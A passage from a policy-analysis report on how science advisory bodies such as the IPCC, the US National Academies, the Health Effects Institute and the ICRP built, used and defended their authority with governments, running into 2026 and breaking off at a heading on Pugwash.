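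Oppenheimer's account may still be partly right about what happened after the decision. In June 1987 the "mechanism" had no name, membership or structure. Officials in Washington and at WMO worked these out over the following year, and in the summer of 1988 WMO and UNEP expanded its task to include policy responses. Agrawala accepts that the Toronto conference and the hot summer may have increased interest in the panel once it existed.

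### Agrawala's counterfactuals

Agrawala also considers whether governments could instead have negotiated a climate convention straight after Villach. He argues that the science was already at least as strong as the ozone science was when governments signed the ozone convention, and probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when they signed a treaty on it in 1979. But in both cases, a coalition of influential governments wanted a treaty before negotiations began. No such coalition existed for the climate, where serious action would affect the energy supply of whole economies, and more credible science would not have created one.

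An intergovernmental panel might also have started sooner. WMO had set up expert panels on climate in 1974 and 1975, when the evidence was too thin to interest policymakers. Agrawala thinks the first realistic opportunity came right after Villach, which means the sponsors could have skipped the advisory group.

Agrawala rejects the remaining option, keeping the group and building on it, because the group had a narrow audience, a vague mandate and too little money. But the sponsors could have fixed some of these faults without handing membership to governments, by giving the group a budget and a clear task, adding experts from more countries, and requiring it to report to governments. Agrawala explains why this group failed without showing that every independent panel would have.

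### Did government membership help?

The best evidence that it did comes from Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations for the UN climate convention of 1992. He told Agrawala that many government officials learned about climate change largely because the IPCC was intergovernmental, and that this made them more willing to negotiate. He also said the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. On the ladder of reach, that would mean the panel gained access to officials, changed how they thought and contributed to a decision.

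Agrawala treats Ripert as a witness with no scientific stake in the IPCC, but Ripert was not a complete outsider, because he had chaired the panel's committee on the participation of developing countries. He also gave the interview five years after the convention. His account of how officials learned is more useful than his judgment of what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can check.

Government membership did not make the panel legitimate to everyone. Few experts from developing countries took part in its first assessment, and Brazil and Mexico in particular distrusted the panel. They pressed for the UN General Assembly to take charge of the climate negotiations and succeeded in 1990. Membership also hurt the panel's credibility, because many people regard the IPCC's summaries as political compromises.

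Even so, eminent scientists agreed to work for the panel, and Agrawala suggests that they did so partly because its founders were rivals. Since no agency or country could run the IPCC alone, they all accepted an independent scientist as chairman and rules that opened the process to scrutiny. Bolin's reputation then probably attracted other respected researchers, whose presence drew in more and helped the panel resist political pressure. The effect of the rivalry fits Guston's view that several overseers can protect an organization from any one of them.

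A small group has advantages too. In a 1999 paper on the advisory group, Agrawala weighed advice given behind closed doors, which can be more specific, against advice that rests on a broad consensus. The 1987 workshops proposed a limit on warming, which a panel that avoids policy recommendations would not have done. Some participants at Bellagio preferred to limit total warming to 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. Weart cites later research that identifies the workshop and a 1990 report to the advisory group as critical to the emergence of the 2 °C target. European environment ministers endorsed that target in 1996, and the parties to the climate convention adopted it in 2010, twenty years after the group's last meeting. Judging the group only by how long it survived would miss this slower influence, which resembles what Weiss called enlightenment.

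Comparing the IPCC with the earlier expert group cannot isolate the effect of government membership, because the IPCC was also larger, had a clearer task and was backed by the United States. It began work after the 1987 ozone protocol and the hot summer of 1988 had made governments more receptive, and it could build on the conclusions reached at Villach. A fairer comparison would be with an independent panel that had similar money, breadth and access to governments, but the sponsors never created one. The main accounts are also not fully independent. Agrawala and Franz worked in the same Harvard-based research project, which, according to *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, produced some of the most detailed histories of the panel's origins. They interviewed some of the same people, and Agrawala had worked for the IPCC in 1994 and 1995.

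## Case history: how the IPCC built and defended its authority, 1990 to 2026

Governments own the IPCC, but its reports are of little use to them unless scientists endorse them. When the panel published its first assessment in 1990, it had no formal rules for peer review, and officials were still learning how to approve a scientific text. The procedure it has developed since then divides control of the stages between authors and governments. The panel changed its rules after several public controversies, but by 2026 its members were struggling to agree even on when to publish the next reports.

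### From outline to summary

An assessment report now goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Outline | Governments, by consensus, after a scoping meeting with researchers and observer organizations |
| Choice of authors | Governments and observer organizations nominate experts; the Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect, selects from them |
| Draft chapters | Authors |
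| First review | Experts comment; authors decide how to respond |
| Second review | Experts and governments comment; authors decide how to respond |
| Summary for Policymakers | Governments approve each line; authors judge whether the wording fits the chapters |
| Full report | Governments accept it as a whole, without editing the lines |

Governments influence a report through its outline, long before they see a draft. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but De Pryck found in *Governmental Approval* (2022) that delegates spend a lot of time on its wording because it helps define what the authors will cover. Some delegates have opposed the term "fossil fuel" at this stage.

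Peer review was uneven at first. In the first assessment, according to Agrawala, the working group on climate science ran a journal-style peer review, while the group on policy responses, where lawyers and negotiators predominated, had no review requirement. Then governments began to negotiate a climate treaty, and lobbyists for the US fossil-fuel industry began looking for faults in the process. In June 1993 the panel adopted two rounds of review for all its working groups and made line-by-line approval of the summaries a formal rule.

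For the second assessment, completed in 1995, between 20 and 60 experts reviewed each draft chapter of the report on climate impacts, about 700 people from 58 countries in all. The revised chapters then went back to these experts and to every member government.

Agrawala also found weaknesses. US industry groups submitted identical comments as individuals, as organizations and through the US government's review, which made a minority opinion look more common than it was. Reviewers who agreed with a passage seldom wrote to say so. Authors could also ignore criticism, and he suspects this happened in a 1995 chapter on the costs of climate change. The chapter valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. In July 1995 governments refused to approve the working group report that contained the chapter. This had never happened before, and the panel had to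 hold an extra session.

### Participation by developing countries

Bolin had wanted an intergovernmental panel partly because developing countries did not trust assessments made without them. Agrawala counted 14 countries from outside the OECD at the first plenary in 1988, 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by experts from developing countries. The 1993 rules also required each chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and each working group to have a co-chair from one.

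The growth later levelled off. Hughes (2024) reports in *The Politics of Approval* that an average of 75 developing countries attended the panel's plenaries between 2014 and 2016, compared with 134 at the UN climate summits. Authorship also remained concentrated, with 14 countries supplying 60% of the people who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%.

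Hughes also counted how often each delegation spoke in the approval sessions of the sixth assessment, using published summaries of the meetings. The EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Money does not fully explain this, since Japan usually sent the largest delegation but spoke much less than India, which usually sent about three people. Three Caribbean states (Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago) together made 6% of interventions. However, most countries that have attended these sessions send only one delegate, which is a serious disadvantage because one person cannot follow several small-group negotiations at once.

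### What governments can and cannot change

At an approval session, the chair projects the summary onto a screen and opens it for discussion one passage at a time. Delegates ask questions and propose changes, and the authors say whether each change is consistent with the chapters. If a few countries still disagree, they meet the authors in an informal "huddle", sometimes in the corridor. A larger dispute goes to a "contact group", which a developed and a developing country co-chair. If that fails, the panel can record the disagreement in a footnote or delete the passage.

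Early sessions were chaotic. A British diplomat recalled that the August 1990 plenary ended at four in the morning, with delegates crowded around the podium and shouting at each other. Sessions still run through the night, but De Pryck found that most government comments make the text clearer. Hughes is more guarded, writing that most interventions replace words or reorder sentences, which may help the reader, but that some added terms make the meaning less clear.

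Governments cannot easily insert a claim that the authors reject, because the authors could discredit the summary by disowning it. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the fifth assessment, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. They became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

Governments can more easily remove or blur a claim. In 2014, after a contact group had spent three days on the material, governments deleted four figures and the related paragraphs from the summary on limiting climate change because the material grouped countries' emissions by income. Opponents feared that negotiators would use the categories in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. When governments met to approve the corresponding summary in 2022, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to add the word "unabated", which would limit a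 statement to uncaptured emissions. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during the session, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

A passage from the 2014 summary shows how a specific statement can become vague. It concerned the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for developed countries:

| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Draft sent to governments | The protocol "does not directly regulate the emissions of non-Annex I countries" (mostly developing countries), and these emissions had grown rapidly |
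| Approved summary | The protocol "offers lessons" on participation, implementation, flexibility mechanisms and environmental effectiveness |

A comment that Hughes places among developing countries' positions had asked the authors to delete the phrase from the draft. An official who reads only the approved version cannot tell whether the protocol worked. In the underlying chapter, the authors wrote more directly that the protocol had limited effects on global emissions, partly because its commitments covered only part of the world economy.

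### Ownership and dilution

In return for this control, governments take some responsibility for the result. De Pryck writes that negotiators generally expect one another not to dispute an approved summary in other UN talks. The delegates who scrutinized the summary often also negotiate for their countries under the climate convention, so if they disputed it there, they would be contradicting a text they had accepted.

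This ownership is limited, because approving a report does not commit a government to act on it. In 2018 the United States joined in approving a special report on 1.5 °C of warming but stated that it did not endorse all the findings. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, which had all approved the report, opposed a proposal for the UN climate summit to "welcome" it.

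Critics say that governments weaken the science to reach agreement. After the 2014 session, some authors complained that they had produced a summary by policymakers rather than for them. The usual reply is that the authors keep control of the underlying report, which anyone can read. The deleted income figures also remained available, because the authors published them in the journal *Science*.

The reply is right about the scientific record but less convincing about what officials learn. Hughes found that authors expect few people besides reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter, while ministers' speeches and press reports draw on the summary. In the dispute over income groups, governments also removed the references pointing readers to the material in the full report.

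The damage also seems to depend on the subject. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the statement that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept those words. The clearest losses are in passages about which countries are responsible and whether their agreements work. These passages are among the most relevant to negotiators, so government approval can reduce a summary's salience as well as increase it.

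The economist Richard Tol, a former IPCC author, has argued that a panel of governments will struggle to judge its members' own policies. The Kyoto passage fits his argument, which matters more now than in 1990 because people have expected the IPCC to pay more attention to solutions since the Paris Agreement, as De Pryck and Hulme (2022) note in *What Has This Book Achieved?*. Some researchers have suggested leaving the most controversial questions to separate bodies independent of governments. Agrawala preferred the smaller change of letting a large majority approve a summary, so that one or two countries could not hold up the rest.

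### The dispute over the 1995 report

Authors' control of the chapters protects the text from political editing, but it also exposed the panel to its first major scandal. In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary on climate science. Ben Santer was the lead author of the chapter on whether human activity had caused the observed warming. Saudi Arabia's delegates stayed away from the small group that agreed on wording with him, then objected when the text returned to the plenary. Santer lost his temper. According to Hughes, the head of the Saudi delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection only when it faced being the one country named in a footnote.

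The approved summary stated that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate". Agrawala describes this line as a rallying cry for supporters of a binding treaty, including governments and the chief US negotiator.

After the meeting, Santer revised his chapter in response to comments from governments and other reviewers. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. He objected that the authors had changed the chapter after the panel accepted it and had removed sentences that stressed uncertainty. Santer and the panel's leaders answered that its rules required authors to take reviewers' comments into account.

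The rules did not state clearly when a chapter became final, so neither side could use them to settle the argument. Agrawala had called authors' freedom to handle review comments as they wished potentially the most serious flaw in the process. In 1999 the panel introduced review editors, who check that authors have considered the comments properly.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

Review editors did not prevent the next crisis. In the 2007 report on climate impacts, the chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate, which is physically implausible for such large bodies of ice. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the chapter's authors kept the date. The claim was not in the Summary for Policymakers,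 so line-by-line approval did not cause the mistake and gave delegates no chance to catch it.

The error became international news in January 2010, when climate scientists were already under attack. Two months earlier, hackers had released private emails from the University of East Anglia, and critics claimed the emails showed scientists manipulating evidence. Inquiries later cleared the researchers of fabricating results. But De Pryck and Hulme think the IPCC nearly foundered that year.

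In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The Council's committee reported in August. It judged the assessment process successful overall but found many weaknesses in how the panel managed it. The IPCC adopted most of its main recommendations over the next two years, at least in part:

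| Problem | Recommendation | The IPCC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could take decisions quickly between plenaries | An executive committee and an executive director | Created the committee but not the new post |
| Leaders could serve for several assessments | A limit of one assessment | One term, with possible exceptions |
| Authors could overlook reviewers' comments | A stronger role for review editors | Revised guidance for review editors |
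| Working groups expressed confidence inconsistently, sometimes with little evidence | Common standards | New guidance for all authors |
| The panel responded slowly to errors and criticism | A communications plan | A communications strategy and a procedure for correcting errors |
| The panel had no conflict-of-interest policy | A rigorous policy | Adopted one in 2011 |

Governments kept line-by-line approval, although people had described it to the committee as slow and awkward.

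The conflict-of-interest policy applies to the panel's elected officers, authors, review editors and technical staff. They must disclose interests, such as a job or an investment, that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion on climate change does not count as a conflict.

The conflict-of-interest policy exempts government delegates because they attend to represent national interests. An author with a large stake in an oil company has to declare it, but Al Sabban could negotiate the text of summaries while he was senior adviser to the Saudi petroleum minister. The policy therefore protects the credibility of the chapters much better than that of the approval session.

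Governments kept using the panel after 2010. In 2015, for example, they requested the special report on 1.5 °C. This suggests that the panel's authority with officials survived, but it is weak evidence that the reforms restored trust, because governments had no comparable body to ask.

### The US withdrawal and the budget

The United States did more than any other country to create the IPCC. On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that it would withdraw from the panel and 65 other international bodies. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so a country simply stops taking part. The US government had already stopped, missing a plenary in February 2025 for the first time since 1988 and nominating no authors for the seventh assessment. The IPCC replied that participation remains open to every member of the UN or the WMO, so a later administration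 could easily return.

American scientists are still taking part. Carbon Brief found 55 authors from US institutions on the three main reports of the seventh assessment. They were nominated through channels other than the US government, and philanthropies and a group of universities are helping to pay for their travel. For now, the panel still has some US expertise, although the US government no longer has a say over the text.

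The money is harder to replace. The United States has provided about $67 million, or around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, but gave nothing in 2025. Other countries covered the gap when the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017, but this time contributions were already falling. The head of UNEP warned at the March 2026 plenary that the panel had spent more than it received for several years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Because the panel relied on one large donor, an election in that country could threaten its funding, even though no government controlled its findings.

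### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The remaining members have been arguing since January 2024 about when to publish the next three reports. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of countries' progress every five years, and the second one is due to finish in 2028. Many European and small island states want the reports in time for it, while Saudi Arabia, India and others want more time.

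Both sides appeal to the interests of developing countries. Saudi Arabia and Kenya argue that poorer countries cannot review several long reports in quick succession. The Cook Islands, Vanuatu and Samoa consider the faster schedule adequate. The Netherlands warned in March that reports published after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. In Cash and colleagues' terms, supporters of the faster schedule emphasize salience, while their opponents emphasize legitimacy.

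In October 2026 the panel met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth session in a row to agree. It did narrow the choice to four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists for the advocacy group Third World Network:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
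| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so only the report on climate science would arrive before then under any of these options. The first and fourth options would still deliver all three reports before the end of 2028.

The deadlock also held up the budget for 2027. Members agreed on one in early December but postponed the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A later Carbon Brief *Q&A* (2026) describes the budget as only partial. Because the timetable is unsettled, authors are writing reports without knowing their deadlines. In March, members had also failed to agree on how to review the panel's procedures, including its conflict-of-interest policy. The panel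 decides by consensus, which gives every government a stake in it but also makes its problems difficult to fix.

### What the deliberation contributes

Two recent papers defend this slow process by considering what the panel would lose if artificial intelligence did more of the work. AI tools can search and summarize a large body of research much faster than a team of volunteers. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) argue that the IPCC's value lies partly in summarizing the literature, but also in the discussions through which hundreds of researchers from different fields reach a shared understanding, and in the agreement between authors and governments on an official text. Oliver Geden, a vice-chair of one of the panel's working groups, co-wrote the paper.

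*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that a chatbot may give two officials slightly different answers to the same question, whereas negotiators need one stable text. It also describes a scenario in which interest groups use AI to produce rival "shadow" assessments from the same research. Governments would then have a reason to defend the official version, because they had influenced it.

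These are thought experiments by people working on the seventh assessment, so they do not measure what deliberation achieves. They are consistent with Jean Ripert's recollection that officials learned about climate change by taking part in the panel. But only officials who attend can learn this way. Of the panel's 195 member countries, 106 sent representatives to the plenary in March 2026, and Hughes estimates that only about 30 play a central part in approving a summary.

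## Case histories: national academies and other standing advisers

Unlike the IPCC, a national academy belongs to its member scientists. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private non-profit organization that Congress chartered in 1863. It and its sister academies of engineering and medicine run hundreds of study committees, and about 6,000 experts volunteer for their projects each year. In 2010, national academies had enough standing for the UN to ask them to review the IPCC. By 2026, however, the US academies faced a president who wanted to end their federal funding, so their recent history is a good test of how much a long reputation helps an adviser.

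### From a request to a report

Most studies start with a request from a federal agency or Congress. Academy staff and the sponsor agree on the study's length and cost, and on a "statement of task" that sets out the questions. The executive committee of the academies' governing board must approve the plan, and the National Academy of Engineering notes that this often leads to changes. The academies also turn down some work. Their *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* rules out projects that have a foregone conclusion or require value judgments, as well as sponsors that people may see as advocates.

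The academies then appoint a committee, which hears from outsiders, usually in public, and deliberates in private. Reviewers who are anonymous to the committee check that the draft covers the whole statement of task without going beyond it, and that the evidence supports every conclusion. A "review monitor", another volunteer, judges whether the committee has responded adequately to their comments. The sponsor is not allowed to see the report until this review is over, whereas governments comment on IPCC drafts.

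### What the 1997 law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees that advise the US government. It requires them to hold most of their meetings in public, as GAO's *Federal Research* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, explains. In 1997 the U.S. Congress amended the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* to exempt the academy's committees, and gave them a separate list of duties that leaves more of their work private:

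| Part of the study | What the academy must make public | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | Names and short biographies, with an opportunity to comment | Staff discussions of members' possible conflicts |
| Gathering information | Meetings with outsiders and the documents they submit | Material that freedom-of-information law exempts |
| Deliberation | A brief summary of who attended and what they discussed | The discussion itself |
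| Review | Names of the principal outside reviewers, after publication | Drafts and reviewers' comments |

Federal agencies may not use the committee's advice if the academy breaks these rules or if federal officials manage or control the committee. The second condition in the act protects committees from their sponsors.

The academy must make its best efforts to avoid conflicts of interest and to balance each committee, but it judges its own compliance. It decides what counts as a fair balance, and it can keep a member with a conflict if it discloses the conflict and considers it unavoidable. The amendment does not define a conflict of interest, so critics can apply a stricter standard than the academy does. The consumer group CSPI counted any financial tie to a relevant company or industry within the previous five years, and it reported serious breaches of the rules on both conflicts and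 balance. In a letter to the academies, the watchdog group POGO (2021) identified conflicts or industry ties among nine of a committee's 14 members. The academies had disclosed conflicts for only two of the nine.

### The diet reports

In *Science on Stage* (2000), the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner examined what the academy gains from this mixture of openness and privacy. He analysed expert advice as a kind of theatre, with a front stage that the audience sees and a backstage where the performers prepare. He compared the academy's work on three reports about diet and health in the 1980s.

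The distinguished scientists on a committee argue, change their minds and bargain over wording in private, then present their report in a single voice. Privacy keeps anyone from quoting an early draft against the final text, but it also means that readers have to take the quality of the discussion on trust. Critics therefore try to reveal what happened in private, or they offer their own account of it, for example by pointing to members' links with the food industry.

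The academy never issued one of the three reports. A committee under the biochemist Henry Kamin had prepared a new edition of the *Recommended Dietary Allowances*, the nutrient levels that US food programmes use as a standard, and proposed lower figures for vitamins A and C. Reviewers objected, the two sides could not agree, and in 1985 the academy announced that it would not publish the report. Outsiders seldom learn what reviewers thought of a draft, but this cancellation made the news, and committee members defended their work in public. A different group prepared the 1989 edition, which kept the old allowances for both vitamins.

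The cancellation could mean that peer review had stopped a weak report or that the academy had suppressed an unwelcome one. The documents that might have settled the question were confidential. Confidentiality helps the academy speak with authority while people trust it, but also makes suspicion hard to answer once that trust is lost.

### The Health Council of the Netherlands

*The Paradox of Scientific Authority* (2009), by Wiebe Bijker, Roland Bal and Ruud Hendriks, studies the Health Council of the Netherlands, which has advised the Dutch government since 1902. In public, the Council keeps to the science and leaves policy to ministers, but in private it coordinates closely with the people who will use its advice. Its staff talk to ministries about how to frame a question, and officials can attend committee meetings as observers. Bijker and colleagues concluded that this hidden work was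 one reason the Council's advice kept its authority.

In Cash and colleagues' terms, contact with officials made the advice more salient, and keeping that contact in the background protected the advice's credibility. American sponsors have less contact, since they help write the statement of task but do not see the drafts. The Dutch arrangement probably works best where few people suspect officials of steering the result. It would be harder to defend where a hostile legislature could demand the minutes.

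The Council published an earlier, Dutch version of the study in 2002, so Bijker and colleagues knew the organization well but were not complete outsiders. They also had no similar council without such coordination to compare it with.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995, despite its neutrality. Guston and colleagues describe how the office negotiated partisan differences within each study so that either party could use the result for its own purposes. Closing the office saved only about $22 million a year. Congress stopped funding it but never repealed the law that created it.

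The office's neutrality may even have left it with few defenders, because a report that suits every party gives none of them a strong reason to fight for the office that wrote it. The office also depended on one institution for all its money and most of its audience, so its good reputation elsewhere was of little practical help.

### The Health Effects Institute

The sponsors of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, distrusted each other and needed an intermediary. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and carmakers to prove that their products did not. The carmakers needed evidence that the EPA would believe, but the EPA did not trust industry research. Chuck Powers, an executive at the engine manufacturer Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to pay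 for an independent institute.

Each side contributed about $3 million a year. The sponsors approve appointments to the board of directors, which then acts independently of them. The board's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs were also members.

The institute's research goes through these steps:

1. The research committee and staff ask the sponsors what they need to know, then design a set of projects.
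2. Outside scientists apply to do the work. The committee, staff and external reviewers assess their proposals, and the board approves the choice.
3. The institute signs a contract with the chosen scientists and audits the quality of their work while it is under way.
4. A separate review committee evaluates the draft report and obtains further reviews from outside.
5. The institute publishes these critiques together with the scientists' own report.

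The sponsors can influence the questions but not the choice of scientists or the findings. The committee that oversees a project does not make the final judgment of its quality. Unlike the National Academies, the institute lets readers see what the reviewers thought, so an adviser can build authority without keeping criticism private.

In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. Cash and colleagues warn about this pattern of high credibility and low salience. The academy advised the institute to improve its relations with its sponsors, look for money beyond the car industry and relax its insistence on equal funding. In response, the institute enlarged its board, found more sponsors, began to study other sources of pollution and reanalysed existing data.

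Both sides kept paying for twenty years, which suggests that they still trusted the institute. But their contributions hardly grew, because the original agreement did not provide for increases. The account in Guston and colleagues' report is also friendly. Its author, Terry Keating, worked for the EPA, and Powers took part in the workshop and is listed as an author of the report.

### A climate report that no agency requested

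In July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 "endangerment finding", the conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The agency's authority to regulate those gases depends on this finding. The EPA cited a draft report by four scientists and an economist. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen all five, and each had expressed scepticism about leading assessments of climate impacts.

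On 7 August the National Academies announced a study on their own initiative, though they usually answer requests from agencies or Congress (Inside Climate News, *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*). According to *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025), two of the academies' endowments paid for the study to keep it independent. The committee considered more than 200 public comments, and more than a dozen reviewers checked its draft. It finished in six weeks, five days before the EPA's deadline for comments, and concluded that the evidence had become even stronger since 2009.

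The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider the academies' input, but the agency still rescinded the finding. The academies were autonomous in all four respects (money, members, question and text), yet they did not influence a government that had already chosen its policy. This is weak evidence against Haas and Stevens, since the same government might well have ignored a report from any source.

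Choosing the question also exposed the academies to a new complaint. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argued that their role was to answer officials who ask for advice, and that a study timed to coincide with a major rule looked partisan. The academies could not respond that the government had wanted the answer, as they can when an agency commissions a study.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, obtained nearly 1,500 pages of the academies' records. In a letter of August 2026, Comer (2026), in *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin*, accused them of setting out to undermine the EPA. His evidence varies in strength:

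- In July 2025 Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, told a donor that the EPA's position relied on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". She therefore had a firm opinion of the rival report before the study began.
- The academies kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of concerns about bias, then made her a reviewer. A reviewer has less power than an author, but the academies have not released the documents that would explain the decision.
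- Comer claims that the academies announced their conclusion in advance, when they called the evidence "beyond scientific dispute". His own footnote cites the press release of 17 September, which accompanied the finished report.

Comer also demanded the minutes of the committee's closed meetings and the staff's discussions of conflicts of interest, and threatened to compel the academies to produce them. The academies had refused, citing the confidentiality of their deliberations and the First Amendment. Hilgartner considered backstage records like these very important to the academy's authority.

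The report by Wright's group also drew criticism for secrecy. Environmental groups sued the Energy Department over it. On the day the academies published their study, a federal judge rebuked the department for preparing the report in secret and ignoring transparency law, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*.

### The judges' manual

A second dispute did more damage. In December 2025 the academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the education arm of the federal courts, published a new edition of a manual that helps judges assess scientific evidence. In January 2026, 27 Republican attorneys general complained that the manual's climate chapter favoured people suing oil companies. The Center removed the chapter from its version, but McNutt left it on the academies' website.

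One of the more serious accusations concerns who wrote the chapter. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, found that over 40% of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme weather matched a 2020 law review article, word for word or nearly so. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, is also affiliated with a law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil-fuel companies. The chapter's named authors reject the charge of partisanship, and contributors to the manual have called its peer review "extensive and rigorous". Copying would mean that the procedures on which the academies base their claim to objectivity had failed, though it would not make the climate science wrong.

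In mid-July the academies published another report on how climate change affects individual weather events. Days later, President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the academies from federal funding (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*). On 7 August the academies took down the reference manual's climate science chapter while they examined how it had been produced. The National Academies said in *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) that they were reviewing procedure, not "the validity of climate science". A spokesperson expected the review to finish by the fall (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*).

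The academies' own principles rule out removing peer-reviewed reports. A chapter in a joint manual may not count as such a report, and the questions about authorship deserved an answer. But the academies had kept the chapter online for months and withdrew it less than three weeks after a threat to their funding, so outsiders could easily conclude that the threat had worked.

### What a long reputation protects against

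Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the Trump administration has removed hundreds of experts from the government's own advisory committees. It cannot remove members of the national academies because the academies are legally private. A new private body could have the same protection.

Neither reputation nor legal form protected their income. In fiscal year 1997, about 85% of the academy's funding, or $145 million, came from the federal government. In 2025 its operating arm, the National Research Council, lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that its spending fell by 8% and that spending on its own work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%. The financial trouble started before Trump returned to office.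 Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reports deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023.

Reputation may have helped indirectly by attracting donors and members willing to pay. The academy collected almost four times as much in membership dues in 2025 as in 2024, and donations also rose. These increases, a hiring freeze and other savings produced a surplus of $3.6 million. The academies also used their endowments to pay for the greenhouse-gas study, which no agency would have funded. But these sources are far too small to replace federal contracts.

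A good reputation can attract political attention. Republicans on the House Science Committee called the academies "one of the most trusted and respected providers" of science to federal agencies and used this to argue for closer supervision, which they described as a matter of national security. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current academy study, said that the leadership had kept a low profile and that this "did nothing to limit the attacks". In August 2026 the academies hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator.

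Although scientific reputation is specific to a subject, as Haas observed, political damage can spread to other subjects. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 were mostly about climate change, yet debarment would threaten federal funding for the academies' work in every field. According to Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026), the courts are very unlikely to uphold such a penalty, but it is doubtful that they would act soon enough to prevent lasting harm.

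## Case histories: scientists' meetings without a government mandate

Governments commission the IPCC's reports, and federal agencies request most of the US academies' studies. Other groups of scientists meet without being asked, because something worries them. They start with no place on a government's agenda and often with little money. Four such groups reached officials anyway. Radiologists published dose limits that regulators could copy, and nuclear scientists took ideas home to governments they already advised. Molecular biologists paused their own experiments until a funding agency wrote rules. Most recently, biologists alarmed by "mirror life" have raised the subject with a series of official bodies.

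### Radiation limits

In 1928 the second International Congress of Radiology in Stockholm created a small committee to recommend protection against X-rays and radium. It later became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Its members were volunteers, and some worked for government laboratories, including Lauriston Taylor of the US National Bureau of Standards.

The commission published its first numerical dose limit in 1934, according to *History of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*. It halved the limit in 1950 and later cut it by about two-thirds, to roughly a sixth of the original level. A regulator can copy a number like this straight into a rule, which is much harder to do with a general warning that radiation is dangerous.

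The commission recommends basic principles and leaves national bodies to write the regulations and codes of practice that suit their own countries, as *The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)* explains. Often the same people did both jobs. Taylor, for example, returned from Stockholm and organized an American advisory committee on X-ray and radium protection in 1929. Malone, who studied the history of these international efforts, sees this as a common pattern, in which a respected international body helps local experts make progress at home.

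Adoption could still take many years. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its main radiation rules in 1991, it based them on the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. By then the ICRP had advised a lower limit for workers, an average of 20 millisieverts a year. The European Union adopted that average in 1996, while the United States kept its limit of 50.

Regulators cite the ICRP's recommendations and use its numbers, which is strong evidence that it influenced national law. It is less clear how different the law would have been without the ICRP. Malone notes that countries such as the UK, the US and Germany had often made progress before the international bodies acted, so the ICRP may have done more to spread good rules than to invent them.

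### Pugwash and the nuclear treaties

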